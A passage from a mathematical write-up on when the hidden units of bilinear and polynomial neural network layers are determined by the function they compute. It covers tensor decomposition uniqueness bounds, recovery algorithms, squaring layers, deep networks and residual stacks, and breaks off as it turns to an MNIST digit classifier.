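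Counting parameters suggests that much wider layers could have identified units. Each unit has 2d + m − 2 parameters once rescaling is removed, and the weight tensor has md² entries. If the units have more parameters in total than the tensor has entries, generic weights belong to a continuous family with the same function. The units can therefore be identified for generic weights only if

R ≤ md²/(2d + m − 2).

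When m = d, the limit is d³/(3d − 2), or about d²/3. At d = 512 that is 87,495 units, more than a hundred times the number Kruskal's theorem covers.

Having few enough parameters does not prove that the units are identified. *Identifiability of latent class models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes) describes a statistical model with one hidden variable that takes three values and four observed variables that take two values each. It corresponds to a four-way tensor with three rank-one terms. The model has 14 parameters, fewer than the 15 dimensions of the space that contains its distributions. But the possible distributions fill only 13 of those dimensions, so infinitely many sets of parameters give the same distribution.

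Even when the dimensions match, more than one set of hidden units may give the same function. Chiantini and Ottaviani (2011), in *On generic identifiability of 3-tensors of small rank*, proved that a generic 4 × 4 × 4 tensor of rank 6 has exactly two decompositions. Over the complex numbers, a layer with d = m = 4 and six generic units is therefore finitely but not uniquely identified. For real weights, uniqueness can depend on the layer, because the second set of units may contain complex-conjugate pairs, which a real layer cannot use.

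Chiantini and Ottaviani also proved a general bound that grows with d². Let 2^α and 2^β be the largest powers of two that do not exceed the tensor's two smallest dimensions. Then a generic tensor of rank up to 2^(α+β−2) has a unique decomposition. For d = m = 512, this covers up to 65,536 units.

Their proof works with small changes to the units. To first order, changing the vectors of a unit changes its rank-one term by

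p′ ⊗ w ⊗ v + p ⊗ w′ ⊗ v + p ⊗ w ⊗ v′,

and all the changes of this form make up the tangent space of the unit. If the tangent spaces of R generic units together contain the tangent space of no other rank-one term, the decomposition is unique for generic weights. It is enough to find one set of units with this property, since generic sets then have it too. For small tensors a computer can therefore prove the result by testing a random example, and Chiantini and Ottaviani extended it to larger ones by splitting the tensor into smaller parts.

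Later bounds come close to the limit from parameter counting. Domanov and De Lathauwer (2014), in *Generic Uniqueness Conditions for the Canonical Polyadic Decomposition and INDSCAL*, list a result which, for tensors whose three dimensions are all d, guarantees uniqueness up to d³/(3d − 2) − d. This gives 86,983 units at d = 512. They also report that *An algorithm for generic and low-rank specific identifiability of complex tensors* (2014) covered tensors with up to 15,000 entries by computer. Apart from a few known exceptions, such as the 4 × 4 × 4 case, uniqueness holds there for every rank below the limit. With m = d, the numbers are:

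| Inputs and outputs (d = m) | Units covered by Kruskal's theorem | Units covered by the best generic result | Limit from parameter counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 10 | 14 | 35 | 35 |
| 24 | 35 | 197 | 197 |
| 512 | 767 | 86,983 | 87,495 |

Domanov and De Lathauwer prove a higher limit for layers with at least as many outputs as units and at least as many units as entries in each input. For d of at least 3, generic units are identified if there are at most (d − 1)² of them. This limit is exact over the complex numbers, where generic decompositions with more terms are not unique.

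Several of these theorems are about complex tensors, but they also apply to real layers. The exceptional weights satisfy polynomial equations that do not hold everywhere, so they have measure zero among the real weights too. *A homogeneous geometry of low-rank tensors* (2025) notes that if a real layer's decomposition is unique among all complex decompositions, it is also unique among the real ones.

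We can test whether Kruskal's theorem applies to particular weights, while the generic results show only that exceptions have measure zero. Allman and colleagues consider this sufficient in practice for statistical models, because one is unlikely to meet an exception by chance. But trained weights do not arise by chance alone. For example, if two units in an 800-unit layer have parallel w vectors after training, those units are not identified, even though 800 is far below 86,983.

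### Finding the units without the weights

Someone who can only run the layer can measure its weight tensor with d² pairs of inputs, but then still has to decompose it. Kothari, Moitra and Wein (2024), in *Overcomplete Tensor Decomposition via Koszul-Young Flattenings*, treat finding the decomposition as a separate problem from proving that it is unique. For example, the uniqueness proof for the five-unit layer relies on directions in which T_u has unusually low rank, but a random direction almost never has this property, and searching for one requires a lot of computation in larger layers.

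Bhargava and colleagues turned this proof into an algorithm. It finds the special directions by solving a system of polynomial equations, then reconstructs the p vectors from those directions. Bhargava and colleagues present it as the first algorithmic proof of Kruskal's theorem, although Taveira Blomenhofer and Lovitz credit an earlier algorithm by Domanov and De Lathauwer. When Kruskal's condition holds with equality, the running time is n^O(k), where n is the sum of the tensor's dimensions and k is the smallest of the three k-ranks. This is fast when one k-rank is small, as in Jennrich's case. For 767 generic units with d = m = 512, however, all three k-ranks are 512, so the calculation is infeasible.

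Sivan then found a polynomial-time algorithm that works under Kruskal's condition and under Lovitz and Petrov's weaker condition. This answered a question that Bhaskara and colleagues had posed in 2014 with a $100 prize. The algorithm avoids the search for special directions by treating the three kinds of vectors together. It places p_h, w_h and v_h in separate blocks of a space with m + 2d dimensions, where they span a three-dimensional subspace for each unit. For a random vector r in this space, the part of each subspace orthogonal to r is a plane. The algorithm computes an antisymmetric matrix from T and r that is a sum of rank-2 terms, one on each unit's plane.

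To build a second matrix of this kind, the algorithm chooses a new vector from the kernel of the first. Each unit then contributes on the same plane as before but with a different multiplier. An eigenvalue problem that combines the two matrices separates the units, as in Jennrich's method, except that each eigenvalue belongs to a plane instead of a line.

This construction also explains the limit of 767 units. The first matrix has rank 2R, and its kernel always contains r. The second vector must also lie in the kernel without being a multiple of r, so the kernel must have at least two dimensions, which requires m + 2d ≥ 2R + 2. For d = m = 512, the left side is 1,536, so R can be at most 767. Sivan's analysis assumes exact arithmetic and exact polynomial roots, and it does not determine how much rounding or measurement error the algorithm tolerates.

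Other algorithms handle generic weights without Kruskal's condition. Koiran's algorithm uses the matrices T_1⁻¹T_k, which commute when there are up to d units and T_1 is invertible, because they share a basis of eigenvectors. With R > d units, they generally no longer commute. The algorithm adds R − d rows and columns to each matrix so that the enlarged matrices commute, then applies Jennrich's method. This works for generic weights with up to 4d/3 units and needs only four outputs. At d = 512, it handles up to 682 units, while Kruskal's theorem covers 513 with the same number of outputs.

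Kothari and colleagues rearrange the tensor's entries into a large matrix in which each generic unit adds the same amount to the rank. The number of units their algorithm can recover approaches 2d as the dimensions grow, but it gets close only in very large layers. For 18 outputs, Koiran gives the algorithm's limit as 14d/9 − 1,458 units, which is higher than Jennrich's limit of d units only when d is above 2,624.

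Kothari and colleagues also prove that no rearrangement of the type they use can recover more than 2d units with this approach. More general rearrangements, whose entries are polynomials of a fixed degree in the tensor's entries, are limited to a constant multiple of d. If the weights are independent random numbers, known algorithms can recover about d^(3/2) units (about 11,600 at d = 512), but they rely on the vectors being nearly orthogonal. The generic results guarantee a single set of units for widths up to about d²/3, so for a wide range of widths the function determines the units but no known efficient algorithm finds them.

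This gap does not matter to someone who holds the weights, because they already have one decomposition and only need to know whether there is another. With up to d units, Jennrich's three conditions may be enough to show that there is no other. In somewhat wider layers, one can test the condition of Lovitz and Petrov, which generic weights satisfy up to (3d − 2)/2 units when m = d. Beyond that, Kothari and colleagues give efficiently checkable conditions that generic weights satisfy in the range of their algorithm. In still wider layers, one can at least look for parallel vectors, which rule out identified units at any width. But even if the weight tensor has a single decomposition, that is not enough to identify the units when both inputs are the same vector, as layer A showed.

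## A layer with three inputs, two outputs and two hidden units

Layer A had two inputs, and its function had infinitely many sets of hidden units. With a third input, a two-unit layer can still have more than one set, but there may be only three. Call the inputs x, y and z, and let the outputs be

f₁ = x² − z² and f₂ = y² − z².

Three products of linear factors can serve as hidden units:

- a = (x − z)(x + z) = x² − z²
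- b = (y − z)(y + z) = y² − z²
- c = (x − y)(x + y) = x² − y²

Because c = a − b, any two of these products are enough to compute both outputs. Layer ab uses f₁ = a and f₂ = b, layer ac uses f₁ = a and f₂ = a − c, and layer bc uses f₁ = b + c and f₂ = b. Their weight matrices, row by row, are:

| Layer | W | V | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | (1, 0, −1), (0, 1, −1) | (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) | (1, 0), (0, 1) |
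| ac | (1, 0, −1), (1, −1, 0) | (1, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0) | (1, 0), (1, −1) |
| bc | (0, 1, −1), (1, −1, 0) | (0, 1, 1), (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1), (1, 0) |

At the input (3, 2, 1), the products are a = 8, b = 3 and c = 5. Layer ab outputs 8 and 3, layer ac outputs 8 and 8 − 5 = 3, and layer bc outputs 3 + 5 = 8 and 3.

Each pair of these layers shares only one product, so no trivial change turns one layer into another. Someone who read the weights would also describe the layers differently. Layer ab has a separate unit for each output and never combines x with y, while the other two each combine x with y and have a unit that feeds both outputs.

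### One function, twelve weight tensors

All three layers satisfy Kruskal's condition. In each layer, the two w vectors are not parallel, nor are the two v vectors or the two columns of P. The three k-ranks are therefore all 2, and their sum, 6, is the minimum the theorem requires for two units, so each weight tensor has an essentially unique CP decomposition.

But the three weight tensors are different. In layer ab, the slice T_2 has rows (0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (0, −1, −1). In layer ac, it has rows (0, −1, 1), (1, 1, 0) and (−1, 0, −1). Both matrices have the same symmetric part, which is diagonal with entries 0, 1 and −1. The layers would give different outputs if W and V were applied to separate inputs. For example, if W is applied to (3, 2, 1) and V to (1, 0, 0), the second output is 0 in layer ab and 1 in layer ac.

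When both projections take the same input, we can add any antisymmetric matrix to each slice of the weight tensor without changing the function. An antisymmetric 3 × 3 matrix has three free entries, so with two outputs the weight tensors that give this function form a six-dimensional family. Each of the three layers gives four members of the family, because we can swap w_h with v_h in either unit, in both or in neither. This makes twelve weight tensors of rank two, and the next subsection shows that the family has no others of that rank. Kruskal's theorem proves that each of the twelve has only one decomposition, but it does not rule out that the other eleven give the same function.

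The similarity measure of Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compares the functions of two layers. The score is 1 exactly when the functions are equal up to a positive factor, so layers ab and ac score 1. The cosine similarity of their unsymmetrised weight tensors is only 6/√80, or about 0.67.

### Why there are exactly three

Suppose another two-unit layer computes f₁ and f₂. The two outputs are linearly independent, so its matrix P must be invertible, and each of its products is a combination αf₁ + βf₂. This combination equals

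αx² + βy² − (α + β)z²,

and its matrix is diagonal with determinant −αβ(α + β). A product of two linear factors has a matrix of the form ½(wvᵀ + vwᵀ), whose rank is at most two, so in three dimensions its determinant must be zero. The only possibilities are α = 0, β = 0 and α + β = 0, which give multiples of b, a and c. Each of these factors in only one way up to order and scaling. The layer must use two of the three, and P is then determined. The function is therefore finitely identified, with three sets of hidden units, but the units are not identified.

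This is a classical fact about conics. Setting a quadratic form in three variables to zero defines a conic in the projective plane, where each point stands for a line through the origin. The combinations αf₁ + βf₂ form a pencil of conics, which all pass through the points where both outputs are zero. These points satisfy x² = y² = z², so they are the four directions (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, −1), (1, −1, 1) and (−1, 1, 1). A product defines a degenerate conic made of two lines, each passing through two of the four points. Four points can be split into two pairs in three ways, so the pencil has three degenerate members. For the product a, the lines are x = z, which passes through (1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1), and x = −z, which passes through the other two points.

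Over the complex numbers, a quadratic form is a product of two linear factors exactly when it is a sum of two squares. Bernardi, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *The Hitchhiker Guide to: Secant Varieties and Tensor Decomposition*, point out that not every quadratic form in three variables is a sum of two squares, since a form of full rank is not. This is true even though two squares have six coefficients between them, as many as a quadratic form. The sums of two squares form a hypersurface, a set defined by a single equation, which here sets the determinant to zero. The determinant is cubic in the form's coefficients, so a pencil generically contains three such forms.

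The numbers in the example are not special. Any two units in a layer with three inputs have four input vectors, which must be linearly dependent. If any three of them are independent, we can rescale them so that w₁ + v₁ + w₂ + v₂ = 0, and absorb the factors into p₁ and p₂. Write q₁ and q₂ for the two products. Multiplying out then gives

((w₁ + w₂)·x)((w₁ + v₂)·x) = q₂ − q₁.

The left side is a third product with real factors. If we call it q₃, the contribution of the two units can be rewritten as

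p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ = (p₁ + p₂)q₁ + p₂q₃.

Generic two-unit layers with three inputs and at least two outputs therefore have exactly three sets of hidden units, like the example. Extra outputs do not reduce this number, because the rewriting works for any p₁ and p₂. With ten outputs, the function has 60 coefficients and the two units have 28 parameters once rescaling is removed, but there are still three sets of units.

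*Effective Criteria for Specific Identifiability of Tensors and Forms* (Chiantini, Ottaviani and Vannieuwenhoven, 2016) describes a naive test for whether an ordinary CP decomposition is unique, which only compares the number of terms with the limit from parameter counting. Where generic uniqueness holds below that limit, the test is correct with probability one on randomly drawn decompositions. The same kind of test would be wrong for almost all weights if it were applied to the function of this ten-output layer.

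The rewriting also applies inside larger layers. If the four input vectors of two units lie in a three-dimensional space, and every three of them are linearly independent, we can replace one of the two units without changing the function. With four or more inputs, generic weights never meet this condition, but training could produce a pair of units that does.

### Layers no wider than their output

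The argument for the example extends to layers with at least as many outputs as units (R ≤ m). If the vectors p_h are linearly independent, and so are the products q_h = (w_h·x)(v_h·x), then the outputs span the same R-dimensional space of quadratic forms as the products. Any other R-unit layer that computes the function has R products whose span contains all the outputs, so its products must lie in this space too.

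If the span of the outputs contains a product that is not a multiple of any q_h, that product can replace one of the units that appear in its expansion. The units are therefore identified exactly when every product in the span is a multiple of one of the R original products. This criterion does not depend on the particular vectors p_h, as long as they are independent.

Finding the units then means finding a basis of low-rank matrices for a given space. *Finding a low-rank basis in a matrix subspace* (2015) proves that a greedy method, which repeatedly chooses a matrix of the lowest rank that is linearly independent of those already chosen, builds a basis of lowest total rank. All such bases have the same list of ranks, but their matrices can differ. In the example, every such basis consists of two matrices of rank two, and the greedy method may choose any two of a, b and c.

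Another formulation keeps the outputs in the tensor. A generic hidden unit has a matrix of rank two, so its term in the function tensor is a special case of the multilinear rank-(1, L, L) terms in *On uniqueness and computation of the decomposition of a tensor* (2018), with L = 2. That paper calls a tensor's decomposition into such terms unique if any two such decompositions differ only in the order of their terms. The matrices in these terms need not be symmetric or have real linear factors, as a hidden unit's matrix must, so uniqueness among these more general decompositions is enough to identify the units.

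For generic weights, counting dimensions shows how many units the criterion allows. The quadratic forms in d variables make up a space of dimension d(d + 1)/2, and the products form a curved set of dimension 2d − 1 inside it. The difference between these dimensions is

d(d + 1)/2 − (2d − 1) = (d − 1)(d − 2)/2.

A random subspace of at most this dimension contains no products except zero. The span of the outputs is not random, because it contains the R products from which it was built. The generalised trisecant lemma is about whether it contains any others. Ranestad, Seigal and Wang (2024), in *A Real Generalized Trisecant Trichotomy*, take the lemma from Chiantini and Ciliberto (2002), *Weakly defective varieties*. In the classical form of the lemma, if a curve in three-dimensional space does not lie in a plane, then a line through two general points of the curve does not meet it a third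 time.

The generalised lemma replaces the curve with any variety, a set defined by polynomial equations, that lies in no hyperplane and is not a union of smaller varieties. If R is at most the difference in dimension, the span of R general points of the variety contains no other points of it, up to scale. The products meet both requirements. They form a single piece because w and v can vary freely, and they lie in no hyperplane because the products of two coordinates already span all quadratic forms. A generic layer with R ≤ m therefore has identified units whenever

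R ≤ (d − 1)(d − 2)/2.

For d = 3 the bound is 1, and the example exceeds it with two units. For d = 512 the bound is 130,305, and R ≤ m is usually the stricter condition. If a layer has as many outputs as inputs and d is at least five, the bound is at least d, so every generic layer of this kind with R ≤ m has identified units.

The lemma is about complex numbers but, like the theorems for separate inputs, it also applies to real layers. The argument of Ranestad and colleagues requires only that the real points of the variety do not all lie in a smaller variety. Products meet this condition because the entries of w and v can be any real numbers.

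Ranestad and colleagues also describe what happens above the bound. With one unit more than the bound, the span generically contains a finite number of complex products, equal to the degree of the variety. They give a formula for the degree when w and v are an ordered pair, and since swapping the two gives the same product, the number here is half of that, or (2d − 2)!/(2((d − 1)!)²). This gives the following numbers when there are enough outputs:

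| Inputs (d) | Largest R allowed by the bound | Complex products in the span with one more unit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 10 |
| 5 | 6 | 35 |
| 10 | 36 | 24,310 |

With four inputs and four units, any four of the ten products can generically serve as the hidden units, giving 210 possible sets over the complex numbers. A real layer can use only products with real factors, so it may have fewer alternatives. With two or more units above the bound, the span contains infinitely many real products, and the function is not even finitely identified. Layer A is in this range because it has two units and the bound for two inputs is 0.

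### Testing particular weights

Rank calculations show that the units of some layers are identified. Unit h has the matrix M_h = ½(w_hv_hᵀ + v_hw_hᵀ). If a linear combination of these matrices has nonzero coefficients for s units, and the 2s input vectors of those units are linearly independent, then the combination has rank 2s and can be a product only when s = 1. A layer with independent p vectors therefore has identified units if all 2R input vectors are independent, which is possible for up to d/2 units. The earlier two-output layer built from x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ is an example.

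Koiran and Oliveira prove a more general result for matrices of any rank, if their column spaces are independent and so are their row spaces. They also give a randomised polynomial-time algorithm that recovers the original matrices from any basis of their span. One can therefore find the units from the outputs alone in this case.

Even if the input vectors are not all independent, it is enough that the p vectors are independent and that, for every s ≥ 2, the input vectors of any s units span at least s + 2 dimensions. If these 2s vectors span r dimensions, then by Sylvester's inequality for the rank of a matrix product, the combination has rank at least 2r − 2s, which is more than two when r ≥ s + 2. Generic weights satisfy the condition for up to d − 2 units. Like the condition of Lovitz and Petrov, it involves every group of units but can be checked in polynomial time, because r − s is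 submodular. The three-layer example fails it, since two units would need input vectors that span four dimensions.

Wider layers need a more general method. Johnston, Lovitz and Vijayaraghavan (2022), in *Computing linear sections of varieties*, study how to find all elements of a variety that lie in a given subspace. This is NP-hard in the worst case, even when the variety is the set of matrices of rank at most one. Their algorithm either fails or returns a list of elements with a certificate that there are no others. Someone who has the weights already knows R products in the span and needs only the certificate.

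Johnston and colleagues prove that the algorithm succeeds for generic subspaces up to a certain dimension. For products of two linear factors, which are cut out by cubic equations, their formula gives about d²/36 units when d is large. The trisecant lemma guarantees that generic units are identified up to about d²/2 units, so between these two counts the units are identified but the algorithm is not guaranteed to certify this. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, but it works with cubic polynomials in d(d + 1)/2 variables. At d = 512 there are 131,328 variables and hundreds of trillions of cubic monomials, too many to handle directly.

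## Networks whose hidden units square a single projection

If the two projections of a bilinear layer are the same (W = V), each hidden unit squares one number, and the layer computes

f(x) = Σ_h p_h (w_h·x)².

The weight tensor of a squaring layer is a sum of terms p_h ⊗ w_h ⊗ w_h. It is symmetric in its two input modes, so it equals the function tensor. Two squaring layers therefore compute the same function exactly when their weight tensors are equal, and Kruskal's theorem applies directly to the function tensor.

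Squaring layers are the simplest case of polynomial neural networks, whose hidden units raise a projection to a fixed power r. Most identifiability theory for polynomial networks is about this family. The trivial changes are reordering the units and multiplying w_h by a nonzero number α while dividing p_h by α^r. Usevich and colleagues call an architecture, meaning a list of widths and powers, globally identifiable if its units are identified for generic weights, and finitely identifiable if they are finitely identified. Both definitions compare a network only with others of the same architecture.

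### The condition for one hidden layer

With one hidden layer and power r, the function corresponds to a tensor with one output mode and r identical input modes. Kruskal's theorem for r + 1 modes requires the k-ranks to add up to at least 2R + r, which here means

k_P + r k_W ≥ 2R + r.

For generic weights, k_P is the smaller of m and R, and k_W is the smaller of d and R. Solving for r gives the condition of Usevich and colleagues, which applies to layers with at least two inputs and two units:

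r ≥ (2R − min(m, R)) / (min(R, d) − 1).

For squares, r is 2. If a layer has no more units than inputs (R ≤ d), the denominator is R − 1 and the condition reduces to min(m, R) ≥ 2, so every generic squaring layer of this size with at least two outputs has identified units. In wider layers with as many outputs as inputs (m = d), the condition becomes R ≤ (3d − 2)/2, which allows up to 767 units at d = 512. This is the same limit as for separate inputs.

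Usevich and colleagues use a layer with three inputs, two outputs and two units as their running example. Its units are identified whenever P is invertible and the two w vectors are not parallel. A generic bilinear layer of the same size has three sets of hidden units. To see where the difference comes from, take any combination of the two outputs. In the squaring layer its matrix is

αw₁w₁ᵀ + βw₂w₂ᵀ,

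which has rank two unless α or β is zero. A squaring unit has a matrix of rank one, so only the two original units qualify. A bilinear unit can have a matrix of rank two, which leaves room for a third product.

With one output, k_P is 1 and the condition fails for squares at every width. The units really are undetermined in this case. For example,

x² + y² = ((3x + 4y)/5)² + ((4x − 3y)/5)².

For R ≤ d generic units, the alternatives form a family of dimension R(R − 1)/2, a quarter of the dimension found earlier for bilinear units. Using a third or higher power instead of a square removes this freedom when R ≤ d. Massarenti and Mella (2025), in *The Alexander-Hirschowitz theorem for neurovarieties*, recall the classical theorem that lists every one-output network of this kind whose functions form a set of lower dimension than parameter counting predicts. For squares, this happens at every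 width from 2 to d − 1. For higher powers, it happens in only four cases: cubes with five inputs and seven units; and fourth powers with three inputs and five units, four inputs and nine units, or five inputs and fourteen units. A squaring layer with R = d is not on the list because its functions fill a full-dimensional part of the space of quadratic forms, as predicted. Its units are still undetermined, since d² parameters describe only d(d + 1)/2 coefficients.

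Usevich and colleagues also show that the units can be identified only if no two w vectors are parallel and no p vector is zero. These conditions are sufficient for powers of at least 2R − 1, but not for squares with two or more units, where x² + y² is a counterexample.

Kruskal's condition again covers only part of the range in which the units can be identified. Stronger results cited by Usevich and colleagues show that, for generic weights, up to d(d − 1)/2 units can be identified if a squaring layer has at least as many outputs as units. At d = 512 this limit is 130,816 units, only 511 more than the corresponding bound for bilinear layers. Above d(d + 1)/2 units, which is 131,328 at d = 512, the squares are linearly dependent and the units cannot be identified.

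### Deep networks

A deep polynomial network alternates weight matrices with entrywise powers. If two consecutive weight matrices form a one-hidden-layer network whose units are not identified, the units of the whole network are not identified either. The localisation theorem of Usevich and colleagues is a partial converse. It uses one small network for each hidden layer, made of that layer and the next one, with the number of inputs reduced to the smallest width anywhere earlier in the deep network, including the input. If all these small networks are finitely identifiable, so is the deep network.

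The proof uses the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the function's coefficients with respect to the weights. Rescaling a hidden unit never changes the function, so each unit lowers the highest possible rank by one. If the rank reaches this reduced maximum at generic weights, a generic function has only finitely many sets of weights up to trivial changes. Finding one set of weights that reaches it is again enough, because the rank at generic weights is never lower than at particular ones.

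Usevich and colleagues construct the example by induction, adding one layer at a time. They set the weights of the earlier layers so that these layers only raise k of the inputs to some power D, where k is the smallest width so far. The last hidden layer then receives combinations of x₁^D, …, x_k^D. If we treat these powers as k independent variables, the last hidden layer and the output form a network with one hidden layer and k inputs, which is finitely identifiable by assumption.

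The remaining step is to consider other changes to the polynomials entering the last hidden layer. With two inputs and squares throughout, these polynomials are combinations of x² and y². Changing their x² and y² coefficients affects only the x⁴, x²y² and y⁴ terms of the output, while adding a multiple of xy affects only the x³y and xy³ terms. The Jacobian therefore splits into blocks. One is the Jacobian of the small network, and the others have full rank because it does. The chain rule then extends the result to the whole deep network.

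If the widths never increase from the input to the last hidden layer, the reduction in inputs has no effect. Every such network with square activations, hidden widths of at least two and at least two outputs is finitely identifiable, which settles a conjecture from earlier work. For the same result with a single output, the last hidden layer needs a power of at least three. The result for squares also holds for networks with biases, which Usevich and colleagues treat as networks with an extra constant input and an extra unit in each hidden layer to pass the constant on.

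Layers can widen again after a narrow one, but only up to a limit. If the narrowest layer has 64 units and the widths do not decrease after it, later hidden layers of squares can have up to 126 units under Kruskal's condition and up to 2,016 under the stronger generic results.

The theorem would be false if the small networks kept their original numbers of inputs. Usevich and colleagues consider a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three cubing units each, and one output. Both of its small networks are identifiable with their original numbers of inputs. But the deep network has 12 parameters after rescaling, and its function is a polynomial of degree nine in two variables, which has only 10 coefficients. Infinitely many sets of weights therefore give the same function. In an earlier version of their paper, they claimed that it was enough for the original small networks to be identifiable,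 which this example disproves.

A network's function can also leave its hidden units undetermined when no layer is wider than necessary. *Minimal Filling Architectures for Polynomial Neural Networks* (Dao and Rodriguez, 2026) describes a squaring network with two inputs, hidden widths 3, 4, 5, 4, 6 and 4, and one output. Its functions fill a full-dimensional part of the space of polynomials of degree 64 in two variables, and removing one unit from any hidden layer makes this impossible. The network has 84 parameters, not counting rescaling of the units, but each polynomial has only 65 coefficients, so generic weights belong to a 19-dimensional family that computes the same function.

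### Finitely many sets or only one

For deep networks, the localisation theorem proves only that the number of sets is finite. Usevich and colleagues give an example with more than one set, a squaring network with two hidden layers that computes

(x² + y²)² and (x² − y²)².

One network computes (x² + y²)² and (x² − y²)² by squaring x and y, taking the sum and difference of the results, and squaring again. Another network computes the same outputs by first squaring x + y and x − y. Half the sum of these squares is x² + y², and half their difference is 2xy. The network squares both to get (x² + y²)², which is the first output, and (2xy)², then subtracts the latter from the former to get the second output. The two networks have different units in both hidden layers, even though the function of each small network within them, taken alone, determines that small network's hidden units.

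The example depends on the identity

(x² + y²)² = (x² − y²)² + (2xy)²,

familiar from Pythagorean triples. Higher powers rule out such coincidences. A theorem by Newman and Slater states that if no two of k nonzero polynomials are proportional, their r-th powers are linearly independent whenever r > k(k − 2). For three polynomials this requires a power above three. Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions and Identifiability of Deep Neural Networks*, call the case of three a polynomial version of Fermat's Last Theorem. They consider the identifiability of networks with a single power as activation essentially settled when that power is large. They conjecture that almost all polynomial activations of sufficiently high degree have a similar independence property, and prove this when the degrees of the polynomials inside are bounded.

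The weights in the Pythagorean example are exceptional, so a function computed with generic weights may still have only one set of hidden units. Usevich and colleagues conjecture that it does whenever the assumptions of the localisation theorem hold. Massarenti and Mella prove it for networks with at least two outputs, provided that all widths before the output are at least two and each power is at least 2w − 1, where w is the width of its layer. Each power must therefore be at least three, so their theorem does not cover squares.

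### Writing products as squares

It is tempting to apply these results to bilinear layers, because every product is a difference of two squares:

(w·x)(v·x) = ¼((w + v)·x)² − ¼((w − v)·x)².

A bilinear layer with R units is therefore also a squaring layer with 2R units. But its squares are never identified. Replacing w and v by tw and v/t is a trivial change to the bilinear unit, yet it changes both squares. For the product xy, t = 1 and t = 2 give

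xy = ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)² = ¼(2x + y/2)² − ¼(2x − y/2)².

Each bilinear unit adds a continuous family of this kind, so the squares are not finitely identified, even when the bilinear units are identified.

Kruskal's condition fails for the same squares, whatever the layer's width or number of inputs and outputs. The two squares from one product have output vectors ¼p_h and −¼p_h, which are parallel, so k_P is 1. The k-rank of the 2R vectors w_h ± v_h is at most 2R. The left side of the condition is therefore at most 4R + 1, but the condition requires at least 4R + 2 for 2R squaring units.

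Results for generic weights do not help either, because squaring layers with paired output vectors have measure zero among all squaring layers with 2R units. Biases cause a similar problem for Usevich and colleagues, because the extra constant unit gives the weight matrix a fixed last row. For a single hidden layer, they solve it with an invertible change of input coordinates, which turns these special matrices into almost all matrices without affecting uniqueness. No such argument can work for the paired squares, because they are not unique.

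The results do not transfer in the other direction either. Take a squaring layer with two units that outputs x² and y². No other squaring layer with two units computes this function, up to trivial changes. But a bilinear layer can use x² and

(x − cy)(x + cy) = x² − c²y²

as its two products, for any positive c, and recover y² by subtracting one from the other and dividing by c². The same replacement works for any two units in a wider squaring layer. A squaring layer with two or more units therefore never has identified units when we compare it with all bilinear layers of the same width.

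It matters whether the architecture requires W = V or training produces it. If the architecture requires it, any alternative must also be a squaring layer, and the theorem of Usevich and colleagues applies. If a bilinear layer reaches W = V only through training, its function can also be written with other products in infinitely many ways, and squaring is a property of the trained weights only.

### Stacks of bilinear layers

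In a deep squaring network, a single matrix connects each hidden layer to the next. In a stack of bilinear layers, the first layer multiplies its products by P₁ to give an output vector, which the second layer then projects with W₂ and V₂. We can replace P₁ by GP₁, W₂ by W₂G⁻¹ and V₂ by V₂G⁻¹ for any invertible matrix G without changing the stack's function. If the output vector has 512 entries, these changes form a family of dimension 512², or 262,144. The function of the stack can therefore leave weights undetermined even if each layer's own function determines its hidden units.

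The change affects the first layer's output vectors and the second layer's input vectors. The first layer's vectors w_h and v_h stay the same, and so do the products its units compute. The matrices W₂P₁ and V₂P₁, which give the strength of the connection from each first-layer unit to each second-layer projection, also stay the same. A claim about connections between units may therefore hold for every choice of G, while a claim about an individual coordinate between the layers depends on G.

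A residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, prevents this cancellation. The second layer then receives x + f₁(x) instead of f₁(x). If we replace f₁ by Gf₁, the second layer would have to undo G on one term and leave the other alone, which a linear map cannot do in general. The effect is already visible with single numbers. Let the first layer compute ax² and the second bx². Without residual connections, the stack computes a²bx⁴, so a = 1 and b = 4 give the same function as a = 2 and b = 1. With a residual connection around each layer, the result is

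x + (a + b)x² + 2abx³ + a²bx⁴.

If a and b are nonzero, dividing the last coefficient by the one before it gives a/2, and b then follows from a + b, so the function determines both layers. With more inputs, the function also determines the terms of each degree separately. The quadratic terms form f₁(x) + f₂(x), which contains the units of both layers, and the quartic terms are those of the stack without residual connections. If the network also has a linear map before the first layer and another after the last, the same G can still be applied to the whole residual stream without changing the function, with these two maps adjusted to match.

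Normalising the vector between two layers to unit length also restricts the changes, because G then cancels only if it multiplies all lengths by the same factor. This leaves rotations, reflections and overall scaling, a family with about half as many dimensions as without normalisation.

The criterion for a single layer also applies to stacks. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues prove that two layered bilinear models of any depth compute the same function if and only if their symmetrised tensors are equal. For three layers and 512 inputs, the full tensor would have eight input modes and about 5 × 10²¹ entries for each output. Their method avoids building this tensor by computing the inner products of the two networks' tensors one layer at a time. It can confirm that two stacks are equivalent, but it does not search for other stacks with the same function.

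The Jacobian argument behind the localisation theorem works for any network whose output coefficients are polynomials in its weights, so it can be used to test for continuous families of alternatives. The test is to compute the Jacobian of a stack at randomly chosen weights. If the only directions that leave the function unchanged to first order come from rescaling and from the matrices G, generic weights have no other continuous freedom. Dao and Rodriguez make this calculation exact for squaring networks by using integer weights and computing the rank modulo a prime. This rank can never exceed the true rank, so if it reaches the maximum, it proves that there is no other continuous freedom. But the test cannot detect isolated alternatives, such as the two other sets of units that give the same function as a generic two-unit bilinear layer with three inputs and two outputs.

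## A digit classifier with ten outputs

Pearce and colleagues trained small classifiers on MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. An embedding matrix turns the 784 pixel values into a shorter vector. A single bilinear layer processes this vector, and a linear classification head produces ten numbers called logits, one for each digit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. The paper shows a spectrum of 512 eigenvalues for the digit 5, so the layer in that network has 512 inputs. For the calculations below, we assume it also has 512 hidden units.

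Everything between the entrywise product and the logits is linear, so we can merge it into one 10 × 512 matrix P. Its column p_h gives how much unit h adds to each logit. The embedding is linear too, so each w_h and v_h corresponds to a pattern of 784 pixels. If the embedding has full rank, these patterns satisfy the same linear relations as the vectors, so we can leave the embedding out of the argument.

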